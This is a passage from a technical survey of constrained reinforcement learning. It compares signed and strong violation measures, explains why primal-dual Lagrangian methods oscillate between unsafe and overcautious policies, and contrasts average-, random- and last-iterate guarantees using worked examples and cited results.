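The bound also limits the strong violation. If one plots N_ε(K) against ε, the area under the curve is exactly V⁺(K), because an episode with a gap of 0.3 counts at every ε from 0 to 0.3 and so adds 0.3 to the area. Now let N_ε be at most C/ε⁷, which is the exponent that Kitamura and colleagues prove. The count can't exceed K either, and the two limits meet at ε_0 = (C/K)^(1/7). The area to the left of ε_0 is at most K·ε_0 = C^(1/7)·K^(6/7), and the area to the right is at most a sixth of that. Hence

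V⁺(K) ≤ (7/6)·C^(1/7)·K^(6/7),

apart from logarithmic factors. With the exponent 2 that Dann and colleagues achieve without constraints, the same calculation gives 2√(CK), so asking for a uniform bound need not worsen the rate.

Uniform-PAC bounds do not limit how large a single violation is or when it happens, so a large one may come after a million safe episodes. The constants can also be very large. For one constraint, Kitamura and colleagues' C grows like S^(7/2)·A²·H²⁵/ρ⁷. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a Slater gap of 1, this allows about 6 × 10³⁰ episodes with a gap above 1.

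Ordinary optimistic learners cannot satisfy a uniform-PAC bound because their margin of error after n visits to an action is typically about √(log K / n). In a run without a fixed end, log K keeps rising, so the margin of an abandoned action eventually becomes large enough for the learner to try it again, and this happens infinitely often. Dann and colleagues instead use a margin of about √(log log n / n), which depends only on the visits to that action and so stays the same while the learner is not choosing the action.

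Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret in every bandit with two actions. If a learner permanently stops choosing one action, there is some small probability that the action was the better one, in which case the learner loses a fixed amount in every later episode. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, and in the remaining runs the losses can grow in proportion to K.

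### From bounded violation to none

Requiring the strong violation to stay below a constant B over an unlimited run is stricter still. By the counting bound, at most B/ε episodes are then unsafe by ε or more, for all ε at once, which is a uniform-PAC bound on the violation with exponent 1. This requires that B not grow with the number of episodes K. Zuo and colleagues call their bound "near-constant" because it omits powers of log K, and with such a factor the number of episodes unsafe by ε or more can keep growing, although very slowly.

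The strictest requirement on expected cost is zero violation in every episode,

g_k ≤ 0 for every k from 1 to K.

This requirement is equivalent to V⁺(K) = 0, so the largest gap, the squared sum and every count are also zero. Stradi and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" only if it meets it.

Stricter measures can make regret depend on the Slater gap, which is how much room the constraints leave. Stradi and colleagues prove that an algorithm's regret bound must depend on this gap if its strong violation grows more slowly than √K. But Yu and colleagues prove √K bounds on both regret and strong violation that do not involve the gap, so these bounds stay the same even if no policy has any slack.

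A constraint can limit the realised cost of each episode, which is the total cost the learner actually incurs, rather than the expected cost. Another kind of constraint limits the cost of each step, using a separate threshold. The coin-flip policy has a gap of zero, but its realised cost is 1 in about half of the episodes, so it breaks a limit of 0.5 on realised cost in each of them.

### Several constraints

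With m constraints, each episode has m gaps, which can be combined in two ways. Efroni and colleagues add up each constraint's positive gaps over the episodes and report the largest total, the maximum of the sums, as do Müller, Stradi and Zuo, with their co-authors. Kitamura and colleagues take the largest gap in each episode and add these up over the episodes, which gives the sum of the maxima.

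If a learner exceeds one threshold by 0.5 in odd-numbered episodes and a second threshold by 0.5 in even-numbered ones, each constraint's violations total 250 after 1,000 episodes. The maximum of the sums is therefore 250, while the sum of the maxima is 500. All 1,000 episodes are unsafe, but only the sum of the maxima includes a violation from every episode. In general, with m constraints, the sum of the maxima is between one and m times the maximum of the sums.

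The difference affects the counting bound. If the maximum of the sums is B, the learner can exceed each threshold by ε or more in at most B/ε episodes, but these may be different episodes for different constraints. With m constraints, up to mB/ε episodes can therefore violate at least one constraint by that much. Müller and colleagues omit the factor m, which doesn't affect how the bound grows with K but matters for a system with dozens of constraints.

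### Strong regret

Strong regret clips the reward terms in the same way:

Reg⁺(K) = max(0, R_opt − R(π_1)) + … + max(0, R_opt − R(π_K)).

An unsafe episode that earns more than R_opt adds zero to the strong regret instead of lowering it. Each of the alternating learner's 500 safe episodes falls short of R_opt by 0.5, so its strong regret is 250.

Reward less obviously needs protection from cancellation. Müller and colleagues bound the strong version of both regret and violation, but they accept combining strong violation with signed regret in practice, because high earnings in one episode can make up for low earnings in another. For example, an agent that manages wealth may be allowed to earn more than any safe method would. Müller and colleagues also give a case for strong regret, in which someone who cannot tell whether the agent used forbidden actions might cap each payout at what a permitted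 policy could earn, paying min(R(π_k), R_opt). The amount by which each payout falls short of R_opt is then that episode's term in the strong regret.

When the constraint is the same in every episode, the choice makes little difference to the rate. Strong regret equals signed regret plus the total amount by which episodes earn more than R_opt. That surplus is at most λ_opt times the episode's violation, as the Lagrangian showed earlier, so for a single constraint

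Reg⁺(K) ≤ Reg(K) + λ_opt·V⁺(K).

If signed regret and strong violation both grow like √K, so does strong regret, with a constant that depends on λ_opt. For the alternating learner, the two sides of the inequality are equal, since 250 = 0 + 1 × 250. Müller and colleagues report that using signed regret would not improve their bounds, and they leave open whether better bounds are possible.

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination, as do Yu and colleagues (2026). Both papers allow the constraint to change arbitrarily between episodes and compare the learner with the best policy that satisfies every episode's constraint. Yu and colleagues explain that regret and violation cannot both be kept sublinear if the comparison includes policies that satisfy the constraints only on average.

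The inequality no longer holds when the constraints change between episodes. If an action is harmful only in odd-numbered episodes and the threshold is zero, the comparison policy can never take it. The learner can take it in even-numbered episodes, earn more than R_opt without any violation, and use the surplus to offset poor episodes later. Signed regret can therefore be far below strong regret even if the strong violation is zero. Zuo and colleagues list Zhu and colleagues' √K regret bound as a strong one, although it bounds signed regret. For a fixed constraint, a strong bound of the same order follows from the inequality, but Zhu and colleagues do not assume a positive Slater gap, and without one λ_opt can be arbitrarily large.

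## Why standard primal-dual learning swings between unsafe and overcautious policies

Signed bounds remain common largely because the standard analysis of the most popular algorithms yields them. Primal-dual methods require little more computation per episode than evaluating the current policy, and most deep-learning algorithms for constrained problems follow the same scheme. Efroni and colleagues left open whether these methods could have more than a signed guarantee. The two-action example shows that the standard updates themselves are the problem, because they keep producing unsafe episodes for as long as the learner runs.

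### The two updates

After each episode, a standard primal-dual method moves the policy and the price by one small step each:

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp(η Q_k(s, a)),

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η g_k).

Here η > 0 is the step size, and Q_k(s, a) is the expected reward minus λ_k times the expected cost over the rest of the episode if the learner takes action a in state s and follows π_k afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales the probabilities in each state to add up to 1. This exponential-weights step multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with Q_k(s, a), so the policy gradually shifts toward better actions. The projected gradient step raises λ after an unsafe episode and lowers it after an overcautious one, but never below zero. Many versions also cap λ.

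In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, and a gradient step on its parameters replaces the exponential-weights step. *SGPC* (2026) describes adding a learned multiplier to common algorithms such as PPO, SAC and TD3 to produce safe variants named PPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag.

A learner in an unknown environment has to replace Q_k and g_k with optimistic estimates. Efroni and colleagues analyse two algorithms that do this. OptPrimalDual-CMDP uses both updates above. OptDual-CMDP keeps the Lagrange multiplier update but, instead of taking a small policy step, uses backward induction to find the best policy for the current multiplier.

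Both algorithms have bounds of order √K on signed regret and signed violation, but the constants differ. Let M be the reward that some strictly safe policy gives up, divided by its safety margin. M is an upper bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier. With m constraints, the multiplier adds a term of about M·H·√(mK) to the regret bound of OptDual-CMDP and about H²(1 + mM)√K to that of OptPrimalDual-CMDP. For one constraint, 10 steps and M = 1, these terms are about 10√K and 200√K, so OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs less computation but has the weaker bound.

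### Where the signed bound comes from

The signed bound follows from the argument behind Liu and colleagues' constant bound, without the safety margins. Since λ_{k+1} − λ_k is at least η g_k, a price that starts at zero and has no upper cap satisfies

g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K ≤ λ_{K+1} / η.

The signed violation is therefore at most the final Lagrange multiplier divided by the step size η. If the multiplier never exceeds some constant B and η = 1/√K, the bound is B√K.

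Unsafe episodes raise the multiplier λ and overcautious ones lower it. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write λ as a starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past gaps. Because positive and negative gaps cancel in this sum, a low λ does not show how much violation has occurred. For the alternating learner, λ rises by η/2 and then falls by η/2, so it returns to its starting value after every pair of episodes while the strong violation keeps growing. Replacing g_k with max(0, g_k) would break the proof, because the inequality would then require that λ not fall after an overcautious episode, which it does.

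An upper cap on the price complicates the proof, since a capped price can end up below λ_k + η g_k. The usual remedy is to compare the learner's prices with a fixed price λ. For every λ between 0 and the cap λ_max, the projected gradient steps satisfy

(λ − λ_1) g_1 + … + (λ − λ_K) g_K ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηKH²/2,

and the right-hand side is of order √K when η = 1/√K. The exponential-weights steps give a bound of the same order on Reg(K) + λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K. Adding the two bounds removes the learner's own prices and leaves

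Reg(K) + λ·SV(K) ≤ c√K for every fixed λ from 0 to λ_max,

where c does not depend on K, apart from logarithms. Setting λ = 0 bounds the signed regret. For the violation, recall that an unsafe policy can earn at most λ_opt times its gap above R_opt, so Reg(K) is at least −λ_opt·SV(K). Setting λ = λ_max then gives (λ_max − λ_opt)·SV(K) ≤ c√K, which bounds the signed violation as long as the cap lies above the correct price.

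Bounding the strong violation would require a comparison multiplier that changes from episode to episode, equal to λ_max in unsafe episodes and zero in all others. The sum of each episode's gap times its multiplier would then be exactly λ_max times the strong violation. But the gradient steps guarantee only that the learner does about as well as any single fixed multiplier, so this proof cannot be extended to the positive parts of the gaps.

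### When every policy is deterministic

Efroni and colleagues believed that the weaker guarantee was "not an artifact of the analysis" and attributed it to known convergence bounds for the underlying optimisation method. The two-action example confirms their belief for OptDual-CMDP, and the proof needs only the algorithm's own signed bounds.

Backward induction returns a deterministic policy, so in each episode of this example the learner takes either the risky action or the safe one with certainty. If it takes the risky action in n of the K episodes, its signed violation is 0.5n − 0.5(K − n) = n − K/2, and its signed regret is K/2 − n. The signed guarantees bound both by c√K for some constant c (again ignoring logarithms), so n differs from K/2 by at most c√K. The strong violation, 0.5n, is therefore at least K/4 − 0.5c√K, so it grows in proportion to K.

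The learner's path is simple if it knows the costs and rewards. For K = 10,000, the step size that Efroni and colleagues prescribe is 0.01 in this example. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.005 with every risky episode, so it reaches its correct value of 1 after 200 risky episodes. For the remaining episodes, the learner alternates between a risky episode, which pushes the multiplier above 1, and a safe one, which brings it back. Its signed violation is about 100, or √K, while its strong violation is about 2,550.

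Other finite CMDPs with one constraint behave similarly. The best attainable reward, plotted against the threshold, is a piecewise linear curve whose corners are deterministic policies. Unless the threshold is chosen to match a corner, it falls between a deterministic policy that exceeds the permitted cost and one that stays below it. As in the two-action example, these two policies tie at the correct Lagrange multiplier, and no multiplier makes backward induction return the optimal mixture.

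### A loop that never closes in

OptPrimalDual-CMDP can play random policies, so it could in principle settle on the coin flip. To see why it does not, let p be the probability of the risky action and θ = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The risky action scores 1 − λ and the safe one scores 0, so each exponential-weights step adds η(1 − λ) to θ. If η is small, the updates approximate a continuous motion, in which one unit of time corresponds to 1/η episodes:

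θ′ = 1 − λ,

λ′ = p − 0.5.

The prime denotes the rate of change. The motion stops only at λ = 1 and p = 0.5, which is the optimal solution. Now consider the quantity

E = (λ − 1)²/2 + log(1 + e^θ) − θ/2.

The slope of log(1 + e^θ) is p, so E changes at the rate (λ − 1)(p − 0.5) + (p − 0.5)(1 − λ) = 0 and therefore stays constant. E is smallest at the optimal solution, and the points that share any larger value of E form a closed curve around it. A learner that starts on such a curve keeps circling the optimum without converging to it.

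Primal-dual algorithms usually start with equal probabilities and a multiplier of zero, so θ = λ = 0 and E = 0.5 + log 2 ≈ 1.193. The probability p is furthest from 0.5 when λ = 1. Solving log(1 + e^θ) − θ/2 = 1.193 gives θ ≈ ±2.17, so p swings between about 0.10 and 0.90.

| Point on the loop | Price λ | Probability p of the risky action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After a quarter | 1 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
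| Halfway | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After three quarters | 1 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

At the start, the Lagrange multiplier is zero, so risk carries no penalty and p rises. The policy is most dangerous when the multiplier reaches its correct value, and the multiplier keeps rising because the policy is still unsafe. When p is back at 0.5, the multiplier is twice its correct value, so p keeps falling and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls, but the policy is at its most cautious when the multiplier passes its correct value, and the multiplier reaches zero as p returns to 0.5.

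Numerical integration shows that a full loop takes about 14.2 units of time, or 14.2/η episodes. In the unsafe half, the Lagrange multiplier rises from 0 to 2. Since each episode changes the multiplier by η times its gap, the gaps in this half add up to 2/η, and those in the other half add up to −2/η. Each loop therefore adds nothing to the signed violation but adds 2/η to the strong violation, an average of 0.14 per episode. The learner exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 in about 44% of episodes.

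The step size affects the speed of the motion but not its path, because η does not appear in E. With a smaller step, the loop takes more episodes, but the swings are just as large. The table shows approximate results for η = 1/√K, the order of step size that the signed bounds require.

| Episodes K | Step size η | Episodes per loop | Number of loops | Largest signed violation | Strong violation |
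|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,420 | 7 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 14,200 | 71 | 2,000 | 141,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 142,000 | 705 | 20,000 | 14,100,000 |

The largest signed violation grows like √K, as expected from the theory, but the strong violation grows like K. Reducing the step size during the run does not help either. With a step size of 1/√k in episode k, the loops get longer, but p still swings from 0.10 to 0.90 in each one.

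The size of the swings does depend on the starting point. If a learner starts with p = 0.5 and a Lagrange multiplier of 0.9, p swings only between about 0.45 and 0.55. But a designer rarely knows the correct multiplier that closely in advance. Sampling noise can also push the learner into wider swings, and the updates do nothing to narrow them again.

The relative size of the two steps also affects how far the policy swings. If the step size is η for the policy and bη for the price, the constant quantity becomes (λ − 1)²/2 + b·[log(1 + e^θ) − θ/2], so a larger b limits how far θ can move. With b = 10, p swings only between about 0.35 and 0.65, and the average strong violation falls from 0.14 to 0.05 per episode. The total strong violation still grows in proportion to K, and the price still swings between 0 and 2, only faster.

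### What finite steps add

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which makes the loops grow. Each step goes straight along the tangent of the current loop. The loop curves inwards, so the step ends outside it, on a loop with a larger E.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with one of the simplest problems of this type, in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. Each gradient step with step size η changes x to x − ηy and y to y + ηx, which multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. With η = 1/√K, it grows by a factor of only about 1.65 over all K steps, but it never shrinks. For suitably small steps, the average of all the points visited still converges to the solution, so the method appears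 to work if only the averages are checked.

In the two-action example, the floor at λ = 0 keeps the loop from growing further. Once the loop is slightly larger than the one in the table, λ reaches zero before the loop is complete. λ then stays at zero while the policy is overcautious, and θ continues to rise. When p passes 0.5, λ starts to climb again. The learner is then almost exactly at its starting point, so it repeats nearly the same loop.

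Capping the Lagrange multiplier too low does more harm than the swings. Efroni and colleagues cap it at M, which in this example equals the optimal multiplier, 1. If the learner runs these updates with exact costs, the multiplier can never exceed 1, so θ can never fall. The probability of the risky action climbs to about 0.90 and stays there, so even the signed violation grows in proportion to K. Any cap above 1 avoids this. Müller and colleagues require a cap of at least H/ρ, which is 2 here.

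### A simulation in a larger environment

The calculation above covers one state, two actions and known costs. Müller and colleagues tested whether the swings also appear when the learner has to explore. They generated a random CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint, and hid the transition probabilities from the learner.

Each action's safety score is 1 minus its reward, plus a little random noise. Each action's cost is therefore about equal to its reward, as in the two-action example. If rewards and costs were drawn independently, they would hardly conflict in a problem of this size, and the learner could satisfy the constraint easily.

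The comparison included the primal-dual and dual algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, and a version of each with regularisation, a term that damps the swings. Every algorithm ran for 4,000 episodes in each of six settings, with five runs per setting. For the unregularised algorithms, the settings were six step sizes from 0.05 to 0.2. Müller and colleagues reported the setting with the best strong results for each algorithm.

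The unregularised algorithms did better on the signed measures. Their signed regret stayed roughly constant or even became negative, which means that on average they earned more than any safe policy could. They did worse on the strong measures because, as the episode-by-episode plots show, the unregularised primal-dual algorithm kept swinging between unsafe and overcautious policies until the end of the run, while the regularised one's swings died down. Ranking the algorithms by signed violation would therefore have favoured the less safe ones.

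Müller and colleagues also found that a larger step size made the swings faster but not smaller, as expected from the constant quantity when the policy and the Lagrange multiplier share the same step size. In the two-action example, their step sizes give loops of 71 to 284 episodes, so 4,000 episodes would cover at least 14 loops.

The evidence is narrow because the published curves come from a single environment, which Müller and colleagues built so that reward and safety would conflict, and the step sizes differ only by a factor of four. They do report similar swings for other random seeds and problem sizes. The strong violation of the unregularised algorithms even looks as if it might be levelling off in the plots. The researchers infer from the persistent swings that it will grow linearly, which is plausible given the calculation above, but 4,000 episodes cannot prove it.

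Müller and colleagues did not run the regularised algorithms with the settings for which they prove their bound. For 4,000 episodes, the theory prescribes a step size more than 90 times smaller than the smallest one they tried. They say that with the theoretical settings, the benefit takes many episodes to appear. The simulation therefore gives stronger support to the claim that standard methods swing than to the guarantee proven for the regularised algorithms.

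### Swings in deep reinforcement learning

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw the same problem when training neural networks. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, they tested the standard Lagrangian method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. In most of the environments, the cost oscillated around the limit, or overshot it and came back slowly. In one task with a four-legged robot, the cost and multiplier rose and fell throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The two-action learner's multiplier also peaks a quarter of a cycle after its gap.

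Stooke and colleagues explain the lag with control theory. A multiplier that adds up past gaps is an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error and so keeps acting after the current error is gone. They build on Platt and Barr's 1988 analysis, which shows that the solution of a constrained problem moves like a weight on a spring under these updates. Curvature in the objective and the constraints provides the friction that would bring the weight to rest. The Lagrangian of a CMDP has no such curvature, because rewards and costs are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state.

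Stooke and colleagues propose adding two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current gap and one that responds to rising cost. This gives a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller. The proportional term supplies the missing friction. In the two-action example, a proportional term of strength β slows the motion of θ at the rate β·p(1 − p), so the loop becomes a spiral that ends at the coin flip. In the robot tasks, it damped most of the oscillations while the reward stayed high. Stooke and colleagues measured the effect by adding up only the positive parts of the gaps over training, so they were already using the strong violation.

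One of their results seems to contradict Müller and colleagues. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the oscillations in cost smaller as well as faster, and eventually eliminated them. But they left the policy's learning rate unchanged, whereas Müller and colleagues changed both rates together. Similarly, in the two-action example, making the multiplier update ten times faster narrows the swings of p, while changing both speeds by the same factor does not affect their width. In the experiments, however, the faster multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robots earned less reward.

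Published training curves can hide the swings when they average several runs. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. If runs are at different points of the cycle, excess in some cancels slack in others, just as it does across episodes in a signed sum. The strong violation avoids this only if researchers compute it for each run before averaging.

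Momentum, a common way to speed up and smooth gradient methods, does not fix the swings. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using theory and experiments, and recommends a controller with a proportional term, as Stooke and colleagues do. Papers from 2026 still treat the swings as unsolved. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the multiplier's lag behind the policy as the root cause of unstable training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the standard method is sensitive to the relative step sizes of the policy and multiplier updates.

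Zhang and colleagues measured how often learners violate the constraint during training, using four common algorithms with different multiplier updates on two simulated tasks with wheeled robots. With the standard update, the learners violated the constraint for 55% to 81% of training, depending on algorithm and task. PID control reduced this to between 45% and 73%, and a more elaborate controller, which also estimates and offsets disturbances, reduced it to between 29% and 71%. These rates include the early phase, before the policy has learned to avoid hazards, so they do not measure the swings alone. They do show that a learner can be unsafe for much of its training even with a better multiplier update.

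It is also unclear which update is best in practice. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. Spoor and colleagues first trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the attainable combinations of reward and cost. They then compared the standard update, PID control and the best fixed multiplier at two cost limits per task. Neither automatic update was consistently better, and the ranking could change with the cost limit even within one task. They attribute this to the slope of the reward–cost curve, which is the extra reward per unit of permitted cost and corresponds to the correct multiplier. The slope varies between tasks and along the same curve, so a controller tuned at one cost limit may oscillate or react too slowly at another.

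## Guarantees for the average policy and for the last policy

A learner's policies can have an excellent average even if they keep oscillating. Anyone who wants to use the result of K training episodes therefore needs to know which policy a guarantee covers. Each successive policy is called an iterate in optimisation theory. Below, a policy is "ε-good" if its expected reward is at most ε below R_opt and its gap is at most ε.

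- Under an average-iterate guarantee, the mixture policy is ε-good. The mixture draws one of the K policies afresh before every episode. Its gap and its shortfall in reward are the signed violation and signed regret divided by K, so this guarantee is a pair of signed bounds in another form.
- Under a random-iterate guarantee, someone draws one of the K policies once and keeps it, and the drawn policy is ε-good with at least a stated probability.
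- Under a last-iterate guarantee, the policy of the final episode is ε-good.

### Which guarantee implies which

The table shows three learners in the two-action example with threshold 0.5. Each runs for 2^20 = 1,048,576 episodes.

| Learner | Mixture | One policy drawn at random | Last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the risky and the safe action | Optimal | Never 0.1-good | Always safe, earns 0 |
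| Takes the risky action in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, otherwise flips the coin | Gap of 0.00001 | Optimal in 99.998% of draws | Always risky, gap of 0.5 |
| Takes the risky action until the last episode, then flips the coin | Gap of almost 0.5 | Unsafe by 0.5 in all but one case in a million | Optimal |

The alternating learner's mixture is optimal only because its policies' opposite errors cancel. Each single policy is either 0.5 above the threshold or 0.5 short of the best permitted reward, so a guarantee for the average policy implies neither a bound on strong violation nor a guarantee for the last policy. The second learner has 21 unsafe episodes and a strong violation of 10.5, which grows only like log K, yet a run that stops at a power of two ends with the most dangerous policy available. A bound on strong violation does not guarantee a safe last policy because it allows rare failures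 late in the run. In the third case, the good policy at the end gives no information about the earlier ones.

Strong bounds imply an average-iterate guarantee because they imply signed bounds. A random-iterate guarantee also implies an average-iterate guarantee. If a randomly drawn policy fails to be ε-good with probability p, then setting N = pK in the earlier inequality V⁺(K) ≤ N·H + K·ε shows that the mixture's constraint gap is at most ε + pH. The same bound holds for its shortfall in reward. If strong regret and strong violation grow more slowly than K, the counting bound implies that the probability of drawing an ε-good policy approaches 1 for every ε.

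A last-iterate guarantee is worth much more if it holds at every episode. Suppose max(0, g_k) ≤ C·k^(−a) for every k, with a between 0 and 1. Since k^(−a) falls as k grows, the sum of these terms is at most 1 plus the area under the curve x^(−a) from 1 to K. This gives

V⁺(K) ≤ C·K^(1−a)/(1 − a),

which is 2C√K for a = 1/2. The same calculation converts a per-episode bound on the shortfall into a bound on strong regret.

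The reverse step also requires that the positive parts of the gaps never increase, which fails when the gaps swing up and down. If the condition holds, the last positive part is the smallest, so it is at most the average, V⁺(K)/K. A strong violation of 10,000 over a million episodes would then leave a final gap of at most 0.01.

Per-episode bounds also control when mistakes happen, which uniform-PAC bounds do not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, study per-episode bounds for problems without constraints. They are motivated by clinical trials, where later patients should receive better treatments as data accumulate. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that its shortfall in round t shrinks faster than 1/√t, and that algorithms which permanently discard inferior actions achieve this rate up to logarithmic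 factors. In some problems with two actions, an optimistic algorithm with a near-optimal uniform-PAC bound still picks the inferior one in a late round t, at a loss of order t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that loss is 0.032 in round 1,000,000, compared with 0.001 at the 1/√t rate.

Liu and colleagues also achieve the 1/√t rate in Markov decision processes, but their algorithm works through a list of all deterministic policies. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the list has 4^100 entries. It would also omit the best policy for most constrained problems, because that policy has to randomise.

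### One policy drawn at random

Suppose strong regret and strong violation are both at most 10√K. For K = 1,000,000, each total is at most 10,000. By the counting bound with ε = 0.1, at most 100,000 episodes fall short of R_opt by more than 0.1, and at most 100,000 exceed the threshold by more than 0.1. Even if no episode does both, at least 800,000 policies, or 80%, are both near-optimal and near-safe, so a policy drawn at random from the run is usually good.

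With the same constants, the argument guarantees nothing until K exceeds 40,000. It also weakens as the number of constraints grows, because each constraint can have its own 100,000 bad episodes. With five constraints, the guaranteed share at a million episodes falls from 80% to 40%.

Drawing only from later episodes, when the learner knows more, is often sensible in practice, but the strong bounds do not support it because all the bad episodes could be late ones. The guaranteed share is 60% in the second half of the run and zero in the last 200,000 episodes. The last policy is the extreme case, since it is a window of only one episode.

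Zuo and colleagues describe the Õ(√K) primal-dual methods of Stradi, Zhu and their co-authors as having average-iterate convergence, and write that such methods apply "only to averaged policies". These methods do lack a last-iterate guarantee, but the label puts them in the same class as the alternating learner, whose mixture is optimal but whose individual policies are all bad. "Random-iterate" would be the accurate label, because a strong bound covers the policies that the learner actually plays, and most of them must be good. For Zhu and colleagues' method, this holds for violation but not automatically for reward, because their regret bound is signed.

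Zuo and colleagues also apply the label "average-iterate" to another method by Stradi and colleagues, where it fits even less well because the method's strong violation is nearly constant. If that violation totaled 100 over a million policies, at most 1,000 of them could violate the constraint by 0.1 or more.

The label also doesn't show the trade-off between last-iterate convergence and strong regret. Zuo and colleagues' own method has last-iterate convergence, but its bound on strong regret grows as K^(5/6). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that bound would allow every episode to fall short by 0.1, while a √K bound would allow at most 1% of episodes to fall short by that much.

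### Deploying a mixture

A designer with only signed bounds has to deploy the mixture, and so has to keep every policy from training. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a policy is a table of 400 probabilities, and a million policies take up 400 million numbers. If each policy is a neural network with a million weights, a million of them take up a trillion numbers. For one constraint, some pair of the K policies, mixed in suitable proportions, does at least as well as the full mixture, but finding the pair requires the expected reward and cost of every policy.

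A random iterate needs far less memory. After episode k, π_k replaces the stored policy with probability 1/k, so each of the K policies is equally likely to be the one in storage at the end. This works with strong bounds, but with signed bounds it can produce a policy that is always unsafe.

Safety is the other difficulty. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the draw, while an individual policy may violate it badly. In the two-action example, this objection has little force if a new policy is drawn before every episode, because a passenger who faces the risky policy with probability 0.5 runs the same risk as one who faces the coin flip.

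The difference matters when a drawn policy stays in use. If a manufacturer installs one drawn policy in each car, half of the cars will always take the risky action. The difference also matters in longer episodes. Suppose an episode has 100 choices between the two actions, with a threshold of 50. A policy that flips a coin at each step has a total cost of about 50, give or take 5. The mixture of the always-risky and the always-safe policy also averages 50, but its total cost in any episode is either 100 or 0.

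### Last-iterate results for known models

Several methods avoid mixtures by making the policy itself converge. The first results with explicit convergence rates assume that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are known. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two such methods for problems with no fixed end, in which later rewards and costs count for less. Both update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier simultaneously, using the same step size η.

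The first method adds a small term to the Lagrangian,

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ·(entropy of π + λ²/2).

The policy update now favours more random policies, as measured by entropy, and the update of the Lagrange multiplier favours smaller values. The problem then has a single solution, and the updates move toward it. The squared distance to that solution shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ητ per step until it is of order η/τ. With τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, this is of order ε², which corresponds to an error of order ε in reward and constraint value. Getting there takes about 1/(ητ) = ε^(−6) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a slightly tighter threshold, the later policies satisfy the original constraint exactly.

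Ding and colleagues state their theory for one constraint and consider the extension to several straightforward. Müller and colleagues disagree, because a step in the proof relies on having a single constraint. Müller and colleagues' extension allows a wider range of Lagrange multipliers, and the number of steps needed for the guarantee rises to about ε^(−10).

The second method uses optimistic gradients. Each iteration first predicts the next point from the previous gradient, then takes the real step using the gradient at the predicted point. (This is unrelated to optimism about an unknown environment.) In the earlier problem with the product xy, 1,000 ordinary gradient steps with η = 0.1 increase the distance from the solution 145-fold, whereas optimistic steps reduce it to about 0.6% of its initial value.

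For constrained problems, the number of steps grows only like log²(1/ε). The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that an episode can start in any state. The speed depends on problem-specific constants, which can be so unfavourable that the result is barely informative for a run of realistic length.

In a computational test, the ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. The entropy method's oscillations died down, but its final reward was slightly too low. The optimistic method barely oscillated. PID control also avoided oscillations but earned much less reward.

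Lu and colleagues' 2026 method takes a different route. An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty for violation. In cost form, with one constraint and penalty strength β, it is

L_β(π, λ) = R(π) − (β/2)·max(0, g(π) + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β),

where g(π) is the policy's gap. The method finds a nearly optimal policy for the current price, then updates the price and repeats.

The two-action example shows why this helps. At the correct multiplier, λ = 1, every policy has the same ordinary Lagrangian value, but only the policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.5 maximizes the augmented Lagrangian. When λ is below 1, the best response is to take the risky action with probability 0.5 + (1 − λ)/β, provided β is at least 2. Each multiplier update then halves the distance between λ and 1. If β = 4 and λ starts at 0, the probability of the risky action exceeds 0.5 by 0.25, then 0.125, then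 0.0625 and so on. The policy approaches the optimum without oscillating, but every policy along the way is unsafe.

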